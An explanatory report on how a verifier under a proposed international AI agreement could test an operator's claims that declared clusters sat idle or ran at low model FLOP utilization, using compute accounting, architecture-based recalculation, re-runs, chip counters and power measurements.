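# Claims of Idle Capacity and Low Utilization at Declared AI Clusters

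## What the operator claims, and how the gap is calculated

An AI cluster is a large group of specialized chips, joined by fast networks so that they can work on one job together. Several research groups have proposed that states which agree to limit AI development should declare their large clusters, report what the clusters did, and let someone else check the reports. Such a scheme has two parties. The operator runs a cluster and declares it; the verifier, perhaps a rival government or an international body, checks the declaration. (Much of the literature borrows the words Prover and Verifier from computer security.)

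The number and speed of a cluster's chips set a ceiling on the computation it can do in a month, and real clusters always do less. Sometimes an operator reports much less and explains that chips were idle, under repair or running inefficiently. This may be true, but an operator who had used that time to train a forbidden model would offer the same explanation, so the verifier has to tell the two cases apart.

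No agreement of this kind is in force; there are only designs, most of which nobody has tried. The accord that six technology executives signed with President Trump in September 2026 is voluntary, and its four points concern internal controls, hacking by AI systems, auditing and regular meetings, according to CNA's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?*.

### What a declaration contains

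*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, proposes that organizations declare which large clusters they own and what large-scale uses they put them to. A large cluster has thousands of high-end chips, and large-scale use means several months of those chips' work. The report on use is much more sensitive. It would include model weights (the numbers that a model learns in training), training data, usage data, training code, and whatever else a check requires, such as intermediate results and hardware utilization figures. Because this material would be valuable to competitors, the paper proposes that operators submit it only through technology that lets a verifier run tests on it without reading it.

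A declaration can misdescribe the work it lists or leave work out. Baker and colleagues divide omissions into hidden clusters and hidden uses of declared clusters. Claims of idle capacity concern only hidden uses, because an operator must declare a chip before claiming it is idle. A violator might have good reason to cheat on a declared cluster. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes one who does banned research on a small secret cluster, then moves to the large monitored one for training because training needs much more computation.

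The proposed defence is compute accounting, which means comparing the computation a cluster did, or could have done, with the sum of its verified declared uses. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a developer who wants to prove that it trained no model above some size verifies every workload in its data centers and shows that they add up to the data centers' total capacity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) allows the sum to fall a little short. The operator verifies as many declared activities as it can, then argues that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. A chip-hour is one AI chip available for one hour.

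The verifier can find idle time only by subtracting declared work from the total, because an idle chip leaves nothing to check. For a declared training run, the verifier can in principle take the recorded code, data and saved states of the model, repeat part of the run in a data center that both sides trust, and see whether the results match. An idle week produces no saved state to compare with. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), which proposes that AI companies publish how they divide up their computing, similarly gives each workload a log entry with its chip type, time window and hours of use, but uses an estimate for idle compute.

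### Why the limits count training operations

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) names two violations that an agreement might define. One is a training run that uses more than a set number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications that neural networks perform. The other is a data center that exceeds a set computing capacity.

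A verifier can check a capacity limit by counting chips, whether or not they are in use. A limit on training runs covers work done over a period, so only chips in use can breach it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) makes the same distinction, using "compute" for the work a customer has done over time and "computational power" for the customer's capacity at a given moment.

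The case for limiting training compute rests partly on risk and partly on convenience. Scher and Thiergart use training compute because the size of a training run sometimes serves as a proxy for how dangerous the model might be. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators already presume that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, though the developer may contest this (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025). Wasil and colleagues put the most powerful systems of 2024 at about that scale. The European Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" but considers it the most suitable approach for now (Slaughter and May, *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*).

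Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that compute is easier to control verifiably than data or algorithms, the other main ingredients of AI, because chips are physical objects. Baker and colleagues found other resources less suitable for accounting because electricity has too many other uses and stored data and algorithms take up too little space.

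The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests enforcing a temporary pause by requiring companies to use their compute for inference, which means running existing models. An operator under that rule would have to explain what its chips were doing, so a claim that they were idle would need checking, just as it would under a cap on training runs.

### From chips to operations

Six factors connect a building full of chips with an amount of work done:

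achieved computation = chips × peak rate × time × availability × allocation × MFU

The ceiling is the number of chips multiplied by their peak rate and by the length of the reporting period in seconds. The peak rate is a chip's theoretical maximum number of operations per second. It depends on the number format, since a chip can typically do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so a declaration has to state which format the jobs used.

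The remaining factors are fractions between 0 and 1. Availability is the share of chip-hours in which chips were fit to run, excluding those that had failed or were under maintenance. Allocation is the share of *available* chip-hours in which chips had a job, so a broken chip isn't counted as a loss twice. Model FLOP utilization (MFU) is the number of operations per second that a model's computation strictly needs, divided by the chips' peak rate. In the chain, it is averaged over the chip-hours that had a job. MFU stays well below 1 even for good jobs, because chips spend a lot of time waiting for data from memory and from each other.

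The closest published formula, in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, multiplies peak FLOP per second, utilization, active seconds and the number of accelerators. It is meant for cloud providers to report each customer's computing to the US export-control authority twice a year. The formula combines availability and allocation into "active seconds", which hardly matters for that purpose. A verifier who doubts the idle time needs them separated, because the evidence that a chip was broken, such as repair records, differs from the evidence that it had no work.

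"Low utilization" can therefore mean low availability, low allocation or low MFU, so the phrase alone is not a testable claim. The chips' software also reports a "GPU utilization", which is the share of time a chip was running anything, and a job with a poor MFU can push that figure close to 100%. "Idle" is also ambiguous. Dean and Larsen define idle compute as hot spares, downtime and new racks that have not started work. A hot spare is a healthy chip that waits to replace one that fails, so it lowers allocation. Downtime lowers availability. A new rack could lower either one, or be left out of the chip count, depending on when the operator declares it.

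### 100,000 chips for 90 days

Suppose an operator declares a cluster of 100,000 H100s, a data-center chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, and reports on a period of 90 days. In BF16, a 16-bit number format common in training, an H100 has a dense peak of 989×10¹² operations a second. ("Dense" means that the figure takes no credit for skipping zeros.) Ninety days are 7,776,000 seconds, so the ceiling is

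100,000 × 989×10¹² × 7,776,000 ≈ 7.7×10²⁶ operations,

or about 77 times the level at which the EU's presumption begins.

The operator also declares its workloads. This calculation assumes that the verifier has checked and accepted all of them. They come to about 1.0×10²⁶ operations, which is 13% of the ceiling. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* describes two ways of estimating training compute that the European Commission accepts: tracking hardware use, or calculating the operations from the model's architecture. Hardware tracking would be circular here, because converting chip time into operations requires a utilization figure, which the two sides may dispute. The verifier therefore has to calculate the 1.0×10²⁶ from the models' architecture.

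When asked about the other 87%, the operator reports 92% availability, 60% allocation and 24% MFU. These multiply to 13.2%, or 1.02×10²⁶ operations, which agrees with the verified workloads to within rounding. The cluster had 216 million chip-hours in total. Chips were out of service for 17 million of them, working but unallocated for 79 million, and running jobs for 119 million.

One can split the missing operations in the same way. Of the 100 points of peak, 8 are lost to chips out of service, 36.8 to chips without work and 42 to inefficient jobs. But this split overstates the loss from idle chips, because it assumes they would otherwise have run at full peak, which no chip does. At the operator's own MFU of 24%, they would have added only 8.8 points, or about 0.7×10²⁶ operations. At 40%, they would have added 14.7 points, or 1.1×10²⁶. The amount of computation that the idle time might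 conceal therefore depends on the MFU, which is itself disputed.

For comparison, Dean and Larsen's sample disclosure shows 7% of compute as idle, while the operator's figure would be nearly 45% under their definition. Their disclosure is an invented example of an AI company's allocation, not a measurement of real clusters, but a gap that wide would still make a verifier ask questions.

### Why a good fit proves nothing

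The operator's three numbers reproduce the verified total, and it is tempting to count this in their favour. It shouldn't count. Anyone who knows that the answer must be 13% can pick two of the factors freely and solve for the third. The accounts in this table all fit equally well:

| Account | Availability | Allocation | MFU | Share of peak | Chip-hours with a job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The operator's own | 92% | 60% | 24% | 13% | 119 million |
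| Busy cluster, very inefficient jobs | 95% | 93% | 15% | 13% | 191 million |
| Most chips out of service | 37% | 90% | 40% | 13% | 72 million |
| Healthy cluster, little work | 95% | 35% | 40% | 13% | 72 million |

The verifier also cannot reject an account just because one of its numbers looks odd. Baker and colleagues note that utilization ranges from below 1% to around 90% depending on the workload, hardware and implementation, and that even physical measurements give no simple way to deduce a chip's rate of computation.

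The accounts in the table are all honest, but a dishonest one could produce exactly the same declaration. If availability was 92%, as the operator claims, but the declared jobs ran at an MFU of 40% instead of 24%, they would have needed only 36% of the available chip-hours to do the same work, because 0.36 × 0.40 equals 0.60 × 0.24. That would leave 64% of the available chip-hours, about 127 million, with no declared job on them. At the same 40% MFU, those hours are enough for another 1.8×10²⁶ operations, nearly twice the total the operator declared.

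The comparison is flawed because the chain gives all the work the cluster did, while the verified workloads include only work the operator has declared. Treating them as equal assumes that the cluster did no undeclared work, which is what the verifier was trying to find out.

The verifier therefore needs outside evidence for each factor, and has three claims to test:

- The jobs were inefficient: 119 million chip-hours of work at an average MFU of 24%.
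- The chips were out of service: 17 million chip-hours went to failures and maintenance.
- The chips had no work: 79 million chip-hours passed on chips that were fit to run.

The out-of-service claim is by far the smallest and sounds the most routine, but it is still too large to accept on trust. If all 17 million of those chip-hours had gone to a hidden job at 40% MFU, the job would have used about 2.5×10²⁵ operations, two and a half times the EU's 10²⁵ threshold.

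## Checking a claim that jobs ran inefficiently

The largest of the operator's three claims is that its jobs ran 119 million chip-hours at an average MFU of 24%. An operator with something to hide has a reason to understate its MFU, since a lower MFU makes the same jobs appear to account for more chip-hours. So the verifier needs to know the actual MFU and whether the operator could have achieved a higher one.

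### Calculating MFU

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a training job,

MFU = tokens per second × operations per token ÷ peak operations per second

The job's log gives the first quantity, the model's architecture the second and the chip's specifications the third.

For most language models, the number of operations per token is roughly six times the number of parameters (the model's weights). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains where the six comes from. In the forward pass, when the model makes a prediction, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many operations, or four per parameter, bringing the total to six.

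The rule leaves out attention, the step in which the model compares each token with the others in its sequence. Attention costs more per token as sequences get longer, so the usual formula has a second term, which *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) takes from Google's work on its PaLM model:

operations per token ≈ 6N + 12 × L × H × Q × T

Here N is the number of parameters, L the number of layers, H the number of attention heads per layer, Q the size of each head and T the sequence length in tokens.

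*Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) applies the formula to a model with 8.03 billion parameters. About 525 million of them sit in a lookup table for input tokens, which needs no multiplication, so N is 7.5 billion. The model has 32 layers with 32 heads of size 128, and it trains on sequences of 8,192 tokens:

6 × 7.5 billion ≈ 45.0 billion

12 × 32 × 32 × 128 × 8,192 ≈ 12.9 billion

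Together they come to 57.9 billion operations per token. Suppose the operator trained this model and the log shows 4,100 tokens per second on each H100. Each chip then did 4,100 × 57.9 billion ≈ 237 trillion useful operations per second, which is 24% of its 989 trillion peak.

The verifier can do this arithmetic without relying on the operator's dashboard, but only after the two sides agree on what to count. Because a model that predicts the next token attends only to earlier tokens, *HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026) counts about half of the attention term, which would lower this job's utilization to 21%. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) omits the term altogether, which would give 19%. That was reasonable for Beam, where attention made up only about 2% of the operations in pretraining, but it makes up 22% in the 8-billion-parameter example. Forgetting to exclude the lookup table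 would give 25%. Any of these rules will do, provided the verifier also uses it to calculate the total operations of the declared jobs.

Large errors are easier to make with mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, or experts. Only the active parameters count toward the operations. Beam has 501 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active, so counting all of them would overstate its operations about 21 times.

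Professionals make mistakes of this kind. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) describes a mixture-of-experts job on 288 chips at Nvidia that reported an MFU of 54% and looked like one of the best in the fleet. The model shrank its data before passing it to the experts, but the training software counted operations as if the data were full size, which gave about three times the true number. The corrected MFU was 18%. A similar mistake in an operator's declaration would matter more, because a verifier who accepted the inflated count would credit the declared job with three times its real work. This is another reason to calculate operations from the architecture instead of taking the software's total.

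### Repeated work and busy chips

Chips that train large models often discard intermediate results to save memory and recalculate them when the backward pass needs them, which is called activation recomputation. MFU excludes this repeated work because it isn't strictly necessary, while hardware FLOP utilization (HFU) includes it.

HFU can be only slightly higher than MFU. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) reports an MFU of 56.3% and an HFU of 57.0% for a model with one trillion parameters. The gap was small because the method recomputed only selected results. If an operator recomputes the whole forward pass, each training step takes as much computation as four forward passes instead of three, so HFU is a third higher than MFU. The operator's MFU of 24% would then correspond to an HFU of 32%.

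Scher and Thiergart imagine an operator who declares a run of 10²⁵ operations when the chips did 1.5×10²⁵. One full recomputation would explain a total of only 1.33×10²⁵, so a verifier who finds a 50% excess should ask what else the chips were repeating.

Chips also have counters that measure work directly. Pedersen and colleagues at Nvidia estimate utilization by multiplying the share of clock cycles in which a chip's matrix units were active by the chip's clock speed as a fraction of its maximum. The method requires no information about the model, and in controlled tests on matrix multiplication it came within one to three percentage points of the true utilization. On 608 real training jobs the average error was 6.2 points, but it was below 5 points for jobs on 768 chips or more. The counter registers all the work the matrix units do, including recomputation, so its reading should be closer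 to HFU than to MFU.

A verifier can catch a second job on the same chips by comparing the counter reading with the MFU implied by the architecture and the token log. If the implied MFU is 24%, a counter reading between 25% and 33% would fit, depending on how much the job recomputed. A reading of 45% would mean that someone had miscounted the operations or that the chips were also doing something else. When Pedersen and colleagues investigated large gaps, they traced them to counting mistakes in the training software, but they were studying their own company's jobs, where nobody had a motive to hide work. The counters are in the operator's machines, so they help only if the operator cannot alter the readings.

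Most monitoring tools display "GPU utilization", which is much less informative because any activity counts towards it. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) notes that when a job spends its time moving data to and from memory, GPU utilization may stay high while MFU drops. So a GPU utilization of 95% neither supports nor refutes an MFU of 24%. A low GPU utilization is more useful, because it would mean that chips that supposedly had a job were mostly idle. The verifier should then treat the claim as one about idle chips, which needs different evidence.

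### Which peak to divide by

A training run's MFU depends heavily on which peak speed it is measured against. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of whether removing dangerous biology from training data makes models safer, reports in its appendix that 128 H100s averaged 558 trillion operations per second each. That is an MFU of 56% against Nvidia's official peak of 989 trillion. The appendix also cites an engineering handbook that puts the most an H100 can achieve in real matrix multiplications at 794.5 trillion, and the same training reaches 70% of that figure.

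The job in the worked calculation, at 237 trillion operations per second, moves around just as much:

| Peak used | Trillion operations per second | MFU |
|---|---|---|
| BF16, best achieved in tests | 794.5 | 30% |
| BF16, dense | 989 | 24% |
| Half the operations in BF16, half in FP8 | 1,319 | 18% |
| FP8, dense | 1,978 | 12% |

FP8 is an 8-bit number format. Chip makers also advertise "sparse" peaks, which count operations skipped because they involve zeros. An H100's sparse BF16 peak is twice its dense one, so dividing by it would also give 12%.

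The 1,319 in the table is a blended peak for a job that mixes formats, calculated with Pedersen and colleagues' method. They take a harmonic mean weighted by operations, because operations in a slower format take more of the chip's time. They also saw the reported MFU rise when engineers debugging a training run on 6,144 chips switched from a mixture of formats to BF16 alone. Throughput stayed roughly constant, but the peak fell. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* instead divides the work of jobs in a 4-bit format by the BF16 peak, which is just as confusing because the result can exceed 100%.

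The choice of peak matters little if the operator uses the same one throughout. Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues (2026), in *EngGPT2*, a report on an Italian language model, measured MFU against a peak of 312 trillion operations per second for their A100 chips. To estimate total training compute under the EU's AI Act, they multiplied the MFU by the same peak and by the chip time, and got 5.7×10²² operations. If they had used a different peak in this second step, the total would have been wrong by the ratio of the two peaks.

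In the 100,000-chip example, the ceiling uses the dense BF16 peak. If the operator measured its 24% against the FP8 peak, which is twice as high, its MFU on the verifier's scale was 48%, and the declared jobs needed about 60 million chip-hours instead of 119 million. The other 60 million chip-hours would then have no declared job, even if nobody had falsified a measurement.

A verifier can also check whether the official peak is realistic by running one very large matrix multiplication on a sample of the operator's chips. *LLMQ* (2025) reports results from this test for several Nvidia products. An L40S reached about 270 of its advertised 362 trillion operations per second, while a 5060 Ti reached 108% of its advertised peak. Judging by the handbook's figure of 794.5 trillion for H100s, even a perfect job on those chips would probably reach only about 80% of the official peak.

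### Where the efficiency goes

The most obvious loss comes from communication, because chips that share a training job have to keep exchanging parameters and the adjustments to them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts this loss at about 10 to 15% with 64 chips. Engineers also split a model's layers into stages that run on different chips, like an assembly line. The later stages wait at the start of each batch and the earlier ones wait at the end, which loses another 15 to 25% with four stages. On a cluster of 512 chips, scattering a job over randomly chosen machines can slow it by a factor of two or three, because its traffic must cross congested parts of the network.

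Training is usually less efficient after pretraining, the main phase. Ciarfaglia and colleagues measured an average efficiency of 21% in pretraining, on up to 512 chips, and 14% when they moved to longer texts. In midtraining, on smaller and more carefully chosen data, they measured 8%, which they attribute to the extra work of processing and masking that data. Efficiency stayed well below 10% in post-training, which turns the model into an assistant. The chips were generating text, synchronizing, running evaluations and working on small batches, all of which leave the matrix units waiting.

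Reflection AI saw a similar decline, from 21% in pretraining to 13.7% in midtraining with sequences of about 32,000 tokens and 7.7% with sequences of about 512,000. Part of that decline may reflect useful operations that its formula missed, because the formula leaves out attention, whose share of the work can grow with sequence length. Reflection AI warns against attributing the differences entirely to efficiency.

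Mixture-of-experts models add communication, because chips have to send each token to the chips that hold its experts and then collect the results. EngGPT2 and Beam are both mixture-of-experts models, which may help explain why their averages in pretraining were similarly low, even though EngGPT2 used at most 512 chips and Beam used 6,144. EngGPT2 averaged 21%, and Beam averaged 18% with the slow periods after restarts included.

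Reinforcement learning is harder to describe with a single MFU. The model makes many attempts at a task, receives scores and learns from them, and most of the chips generate the attempts. Reflection AI used between 3.9 and 5.4 chips for generation for every chip it used for training. The software used in *Planner-R1* (2025) reports an MFU only for the learning step. With Reflection AI's proportions, that MFU would cover at most about a fifth of the chips. *ThunderSync* (2026) instead divides the learning work by the time of the complete cycle, including the time that the training chips spend waiting for attempts. Under that definition, generating attempts and training at the same time raises MFU even though no calculation runs faster. A verifier who receives an MFU for reinforcement learning has to ask which chips and which hours it covers.

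Fetching parameters from memory can limit how efficiently a chip serves a finished model to users. The model generates text one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to fetch parameters and then do only a little arithmetic with them. Serving many users at once lets the chip do more arithmetic per fetch, but a service with few users, or one that must reply very quickly, can't always do that.

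Some legitimate workloads have an even lower MFU. *EvoSkillRec* (2026) measured 1.43% for a model that ranks videos for recommendation, and reports that low figures are common for models that consist mostly of lookup tables. A verifier who judged a video company by the MFU expected of language-model pretraining would wrongly accuse it.

Simple mistakes can also make jobs inefficient. Pedersen and colleagues describe a team that left a debugging option switched on while training a robot model on 256 H100s. The option made the chips run a check over a much slower channel during every exchange of data, so the matrix units sat idle for most of each step. When the team removed it, utilization rose 2.5 times. Reflection AI found a similar but smaller fault, a normalization routine that crowded out communication on the chip. Replacing it cut the time per step by 10%.

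### What real clusters achieve

People in the industry often treat 30 to 50% as the normal range for training. Pedersen and colleagues write that Nvidia's internal review considered 35 to 50% healthy, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends a target above 40%. In 2026 The Information quoted a researcher who said that most of the competitors of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, found it hard to get past 40%. The same article gave xAI's own MFU as around 11% in recent weeks, according to a person who had seen the figure in an internal memo. (Business Insider had reported on the memo earlier.)

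Measurements that people have published are more scattered, and they cover very different things:

| Source | What the figure covers | MFU |
|---|---|---|
| *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* | One test configuration, one trillion parameters | 56.3% |
| *Deep Ignorance* | One project's training runs, 128 H100s | 56% |
| Ciarfaglia and colleagues | One pretraining run, up to 512 A100s | 21% on average, 31% at best |
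| Reflection AI | One pretraining run, 6,144 GB300s | 21% at steady speed, 18% with restarts |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 608 jobs of one research group, 8 to 5,888 H100s each | 25.1% on average |
| Pedersen and colleagues | Training across a group of Nvidia's internal clusters | about 20% |
| The Information | xAI's roughly 500,000 chips | about 11% |

The two highest figures come from favourable conditions. The trillion-parameter result, from 2022, is a speed test of a new method, and *Deep Ignorance* trained a conventional model of about 7 billion parameters on short sequences. These figures show what good engineers can get out of the hardware when the work suits it, but they are not a good guide to a large company's ordinary mixture of experiments.

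The 608 jobs are the best published evidence for checking such a claim. Twenty-six people ran them over two weeks in August and September 2025, using 80 different configurations. Efficiency averaged 25.1% with a standard deviation of 10.9 points, so jobs at 15% or 35% were not unusual. Size did not predict efficiency in any simple way. Jobs on 1,024 chips averaged 35%, while those on 5,888 chips averaged 13.6%. The 25.1% average counts every job equally, but weighting the jobs by their number of chips, which is closer to what a verifier cares about, gives about 23%. The counting mistakes described above inflated the figures for some jobs, though the average from the chips' own counters was almost identical, at 25.0%.

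The 20% figure for Nvidia's internal clusters covers only the roughly one-fifth of workloads with a reported MFU, so the efficiency of the other four-fifths was unknown.

The xAI figure, the 11% that the rival researcher called "appallingly low", needs more caution because it reached the public through a person who had seen a memo. The Information attributes low utilization partly to researchers working in bursts. They use chips heavily during an experiment and much less while they study the results and decide what to try next. In the terms used here, some of that is low allocation. If xAI's average included chips that had no job, it should be compared with the 13% of peak that the operator's whole cluster achieved, not the 24% that the operator's jobs achieved. The operator would then look slightly better than xAI.

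Wccftech's *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs* attributes the low utilization to immature software and networking, and contrasts xAI with Meta at 43% and Google at 46%. The Meta and Google figures closely match ones the companies published for single training runs, of Llama 3 and PaLM respectively, so a verifier shouldn't treat them as fleet-wide averages. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* gives the mix of chip types in one of xAI's data centers as a likely reason it was poorly suited to training.

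The evidence suggests that 30 to 50% describes well-tuned pretraining, and that people quote it as typical because they prefer to publish tuned runs. Most of the recent figures in the table are below 30%, so the operator's 24% is ordinary. That removes one reason for suspicion but is not evidence that the figure is true, since a cheating operator could read the same papers and choose an ordinary number.

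### Testing the operator's 24%

The verifier should first get the operator's definitions in writing. For each job, the operator states the number format, the peak chip performance, how it counts attention and expert operations, and which chips and hours the claimed MFU covers. The verifier then recalculates the MFU from the architecture and the token logs.

Next, the verifier should break down the average by type of work. Suppose half of the 119 million chip-hours went to pretraining at 36%, and half to reinforcement learning and inference at 12%. The average is 24%, and both halves look plausible next to published work. If the operator had instead reported 24% for each half, the pretraining figure would be unexceptional, but the reinforcement learning figure would be surprisingly high, and the verifier should ask how the operator achieved it. Comparisons work best between jobs of the same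 type, on the same chip and at a similar scale. The operator's own history may be the best comparison. If a similar model trained at 35% last quarter and at 20% this quarter, someone in the company should be able to explain what changed.

The verifier can then pick random segments of declared jobs, after the reporting period has ended, and re-run them with the operator's code on the same type and number of chips. Using fewer chips would take less compute but would make many jobs look more efficient than they were, because communication losses tend to grow with scale. Even at full scale, a re-run takes little compute. Two hours on 6,000 chips is 12,000 chip-hours, or about 0.01% of the chip-hours that the declared jobs used.

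The re-run has to last long enough for the job to reach its normal efficiency. After restarts, Reflection AI's pretraining run typically took 34 minutes to return to 90% of its normal MFU and 50 minutes to reach 95%, so a ten-minute test would make an efficient job look slow. A verifier could adopt the timing rules in *EvoSkillRec* with a longer warm-up, although that paper used only six chips. It discards the first 30 steps as warm-up, times the next 150 in three groups, uses the slowest chip's time for each group, and accepts the result only if the groups agree closely.

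A re-run that comes out near 24% shows that this code runs at this speed on these machines, but not that the operator used it. A cheat might have trained the declared model with a fast version, used the spare time for something else, and kept a slow version to show to inspectors. Slowing a program down is easy, as the robot team discovered by accident. To guard against this, the operator can file a cryptographic fingerprint of its code and settings when each job starts, and the verifier can then check that the re-run uses the same version. If the slow code did run, it occupied the chips, however inefficiently, and the verifier can use the chips' counters to check whether anything else ran beside it.

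The verifier should also ask for a profile, a detailed record of what a chip was doing during a few steps of the job. A profile led the robot team to the debugging option. An honest operator can use one to show what took the time, such as waiting for data from other chips, and an outside engineer can judge whether that makes sense for the job.

These checks test the MFU that the operator achieved, but it is harder to establish the MFU it could have achieved. Baker and colleagues suggest starting from the best MFU that anyone has achieved on similar workloads and clusters, using both private and public data, and refining the estimate with theoretical models of the hardware. They still expect significant error bars. An operator might also find an improvement that outsiders don't know about, finish its declared work early and use the time saved for other work. Baker and colleagues think that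 this kind of improvement could show up in physical measurements, such as power.

In the worked example, the verifier might conclude that jobs like these could have averaged 35% utilization. They would then have needed about 82 million chip-hours, about 37 million fewer than the operator claims. Those 37 million stay in doubt unless the re-run and the fingerprints persuade the verifier that the operator used all 119 million.

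### Why an honest figure can rise within months

Low efficiency often results from undiscovered problems, some of which can be fixed quickly once found. The robot team's utilization rose 2.5 times after it changed a single setting. Reflection AI credits its 21% to a series of optimizations, including the new normalization routine. According to Wccftech, xAI is aiming for 50% but has set no date. Within one run, Ciarfaglia and colleagues saw peaks of 31% against an average of 21%, so their hardware and software could already do better than they usually did.

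If the operator's MFU jumps from 24% to 36% in the next report, the earlier figure may have been a lie, or the jobs may have become more efficient. Engineers keep dated records of changes to their code, so the verifier can check. The debugging option in the robot team's case, for example, entered the shared code as a recorded change. The verifier can look for the change the operator credits for the improvement, undo it in a re-run, and see whether the old speed returns.

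The jump also means that last quarter's figure can't be used to estimate the cluster's output. The same 119 million chip-hours at 36% would yield about 1.5×10²⁶ operations instead of 1.0×10²⁶, with no new chips. Any MFU that the verifier accepts should therefore apply only to one reporting period and to the code that produced it, and the operator should have to justify it again in the next period.

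## What power measurements can and cannot settle

Most of the evidence for an MFU claim comes from the operator's own logs and counters, but a verifier can measure power independently by putting its own sealed meter on the cable that feeds a server. From the readings, the verifier can usually tell whether chips stood idle. It is much harder to tell how efficiently busy chips worked, and power readings cannot show whether the work was useful.

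### What a chip spends power on

A chip uses power to do operations and to move data to and from memory and other devices. It also loses power to leakage, the current that flows through its transistors even when they do nothing. Baker and colleagues point out that the power spent on operations depends on their number format, and the power spent on moving data depends on how much data the job needs per operation. Two jobs can therefore draw the same power while doing very different amounts of arithmetic.

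A chip's operations per second rise in proportion to its clock speed, but its power draw rises by a larger proportion, so a chip that runs a little slower can do more work per watt. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta used this when it planned a site for 83,000 GB200s, an Nvidia chip newer than the H100. In Meta's simulations, lowering each chip's power limit from 1,200 to 1,000 W reduced its training performance by about 5%, and lowering it to 900 W reduced it by about 12%. An operator who wanted a hidden job to draw less power could do the same and keep most of the speed.

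A chip with no work still draws power, partly because leakage never stops. *The Model Parking Tax* (2026) measured 71.8 W on an H100 with no program loaded, about a tenth of the chip's 700 W rating. With a program open but doing nothing, the chip drew 121.7 W and its clock ran at 1,980 MHz instead of 345 MHz. The amount of memory the program filled made no measurable difference.

In *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026) recorded the same behaviour on 756 chips of six types in a university cluster over 31 days. One L40S, a data-center chip with half the H100's power rating, drew around 110 W while its program waited, and its power fell to about 35 W only after the program ended. In a separate test, they kept a chip waiting for 34 minutes, and its power stayed high throughout. They suspect that manufacturers keep the clock speed high so that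 the chip can respond quickly when work returns.

At the other extreme, *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) reports about 695 W per H100 during Linpack, a supercomputer benchmark that solves large systems of equations. Training usually draws less. In *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (2024), Latif, Newkirk and colleagues measured a server with eight H100s while it trained a language model and an image classifier. The server's measured power peaked at about 8.4 kW, below its 10.2 kW rating, even though its GPUs were close to full utilization.

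| Hardware | State | Draw | Share of rated power |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | No program loaded | 72 W | 10% |
| H100 | Program loaded, nothing running | 122 W | 17% |
| A100 | No program loaded | 54 W | 18% |
| A100 | Program loaded, nothing running | 80 W | 27% |
| L40S | No program loaded | 36 W | 10% |
| L40S | Program loaded, nothing running | 102 W | 29% |
| H100 | Linpack benchmark | 695 W | 99% |
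| Server with eight H100s | Highest reading in training | 8.4 kW | 82% |

A verifier who assumes that busy chips draw their rated power will overestimate how much power they use. In *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025), that assumption gave errors of 27 to 37% for eight-chip servers in training. A model that predicted power from the operations each server performed reduced the error to 11.5%.

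### How closely power follows MFU

Niklas Enskat and Philipp Wiesner of Technische Universität Berlin tested the relation in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power*, so that engineers who simulate clusters could estimate power without running the hardware. They made almost 3,000 single-chip training runs on five types of Nvidia chip (the A100, L40, L4, Quadro RTX 5000 and RTX 4070 Ti) and AMD's MI210. They varied the model being trained, the number format, the sequence length and the batch size, which is the number of sequences a chip processes at once. They repeated every combination four times and recorded the power the chip reported.

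Straight lines fitted separately for each type of chip predicted power from MFU with an average error of around 10%, ranging from 3.5% on the L4 to 13.7% on the MI210. The lines had very different slopes. One more percentage point of MFU added 4.49 W on the A100 but only 1.21 W on the MI210, so a verifier would need a separate line for every type of chip.

When Enskat and Wiesner fitted a separate line for each combination of chip, number format and batch size, the average error fell to about 1%, which is not far above the difference between repeats of the same run. Sequence length made no measurable difference. They measured the 1% error on the same runs they used to fit the lines, so the error on new jobs could be larger.

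The L4's error was low because this small inference chip drew between 63 and 70 W whatever it was doing. Its power was easy to predict but gave almost no information about its MFU.

The straight line failed at a batch size of 1, where a chip spends most of its time waiting for memory. MFU fell below 1.3% on all six chips, while power stayed near 60% of its level at a batch size of 128. The A100 drew 189 W at an MFU of 0.4% and 307 W at 28.1%, so it did about 70 times as much useful work with only 1.6 times the power. On the data-center chips, the straight line underestimated power at a batch size of 1 by 70 to 120 W.

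Enskat and Wiesner used one chip at a time, so their lines leave out the communication between chips that slows large jobs. Their chips were mostly older or smaller models, none of them an H100 or newer, and their largest language model had 3 billion parameters. They tested only training, and they expect the relation to break down when a model generates text for users, because memory also limits that work. They think one set of calibration runs would be enough to extend the method to a new chip. The 11.5% error on eight-chip H100 servers is about the size of their per-chip errors, which is mildly encouraging, but a verifier should still do its own calibration on H100s before relying on the method.

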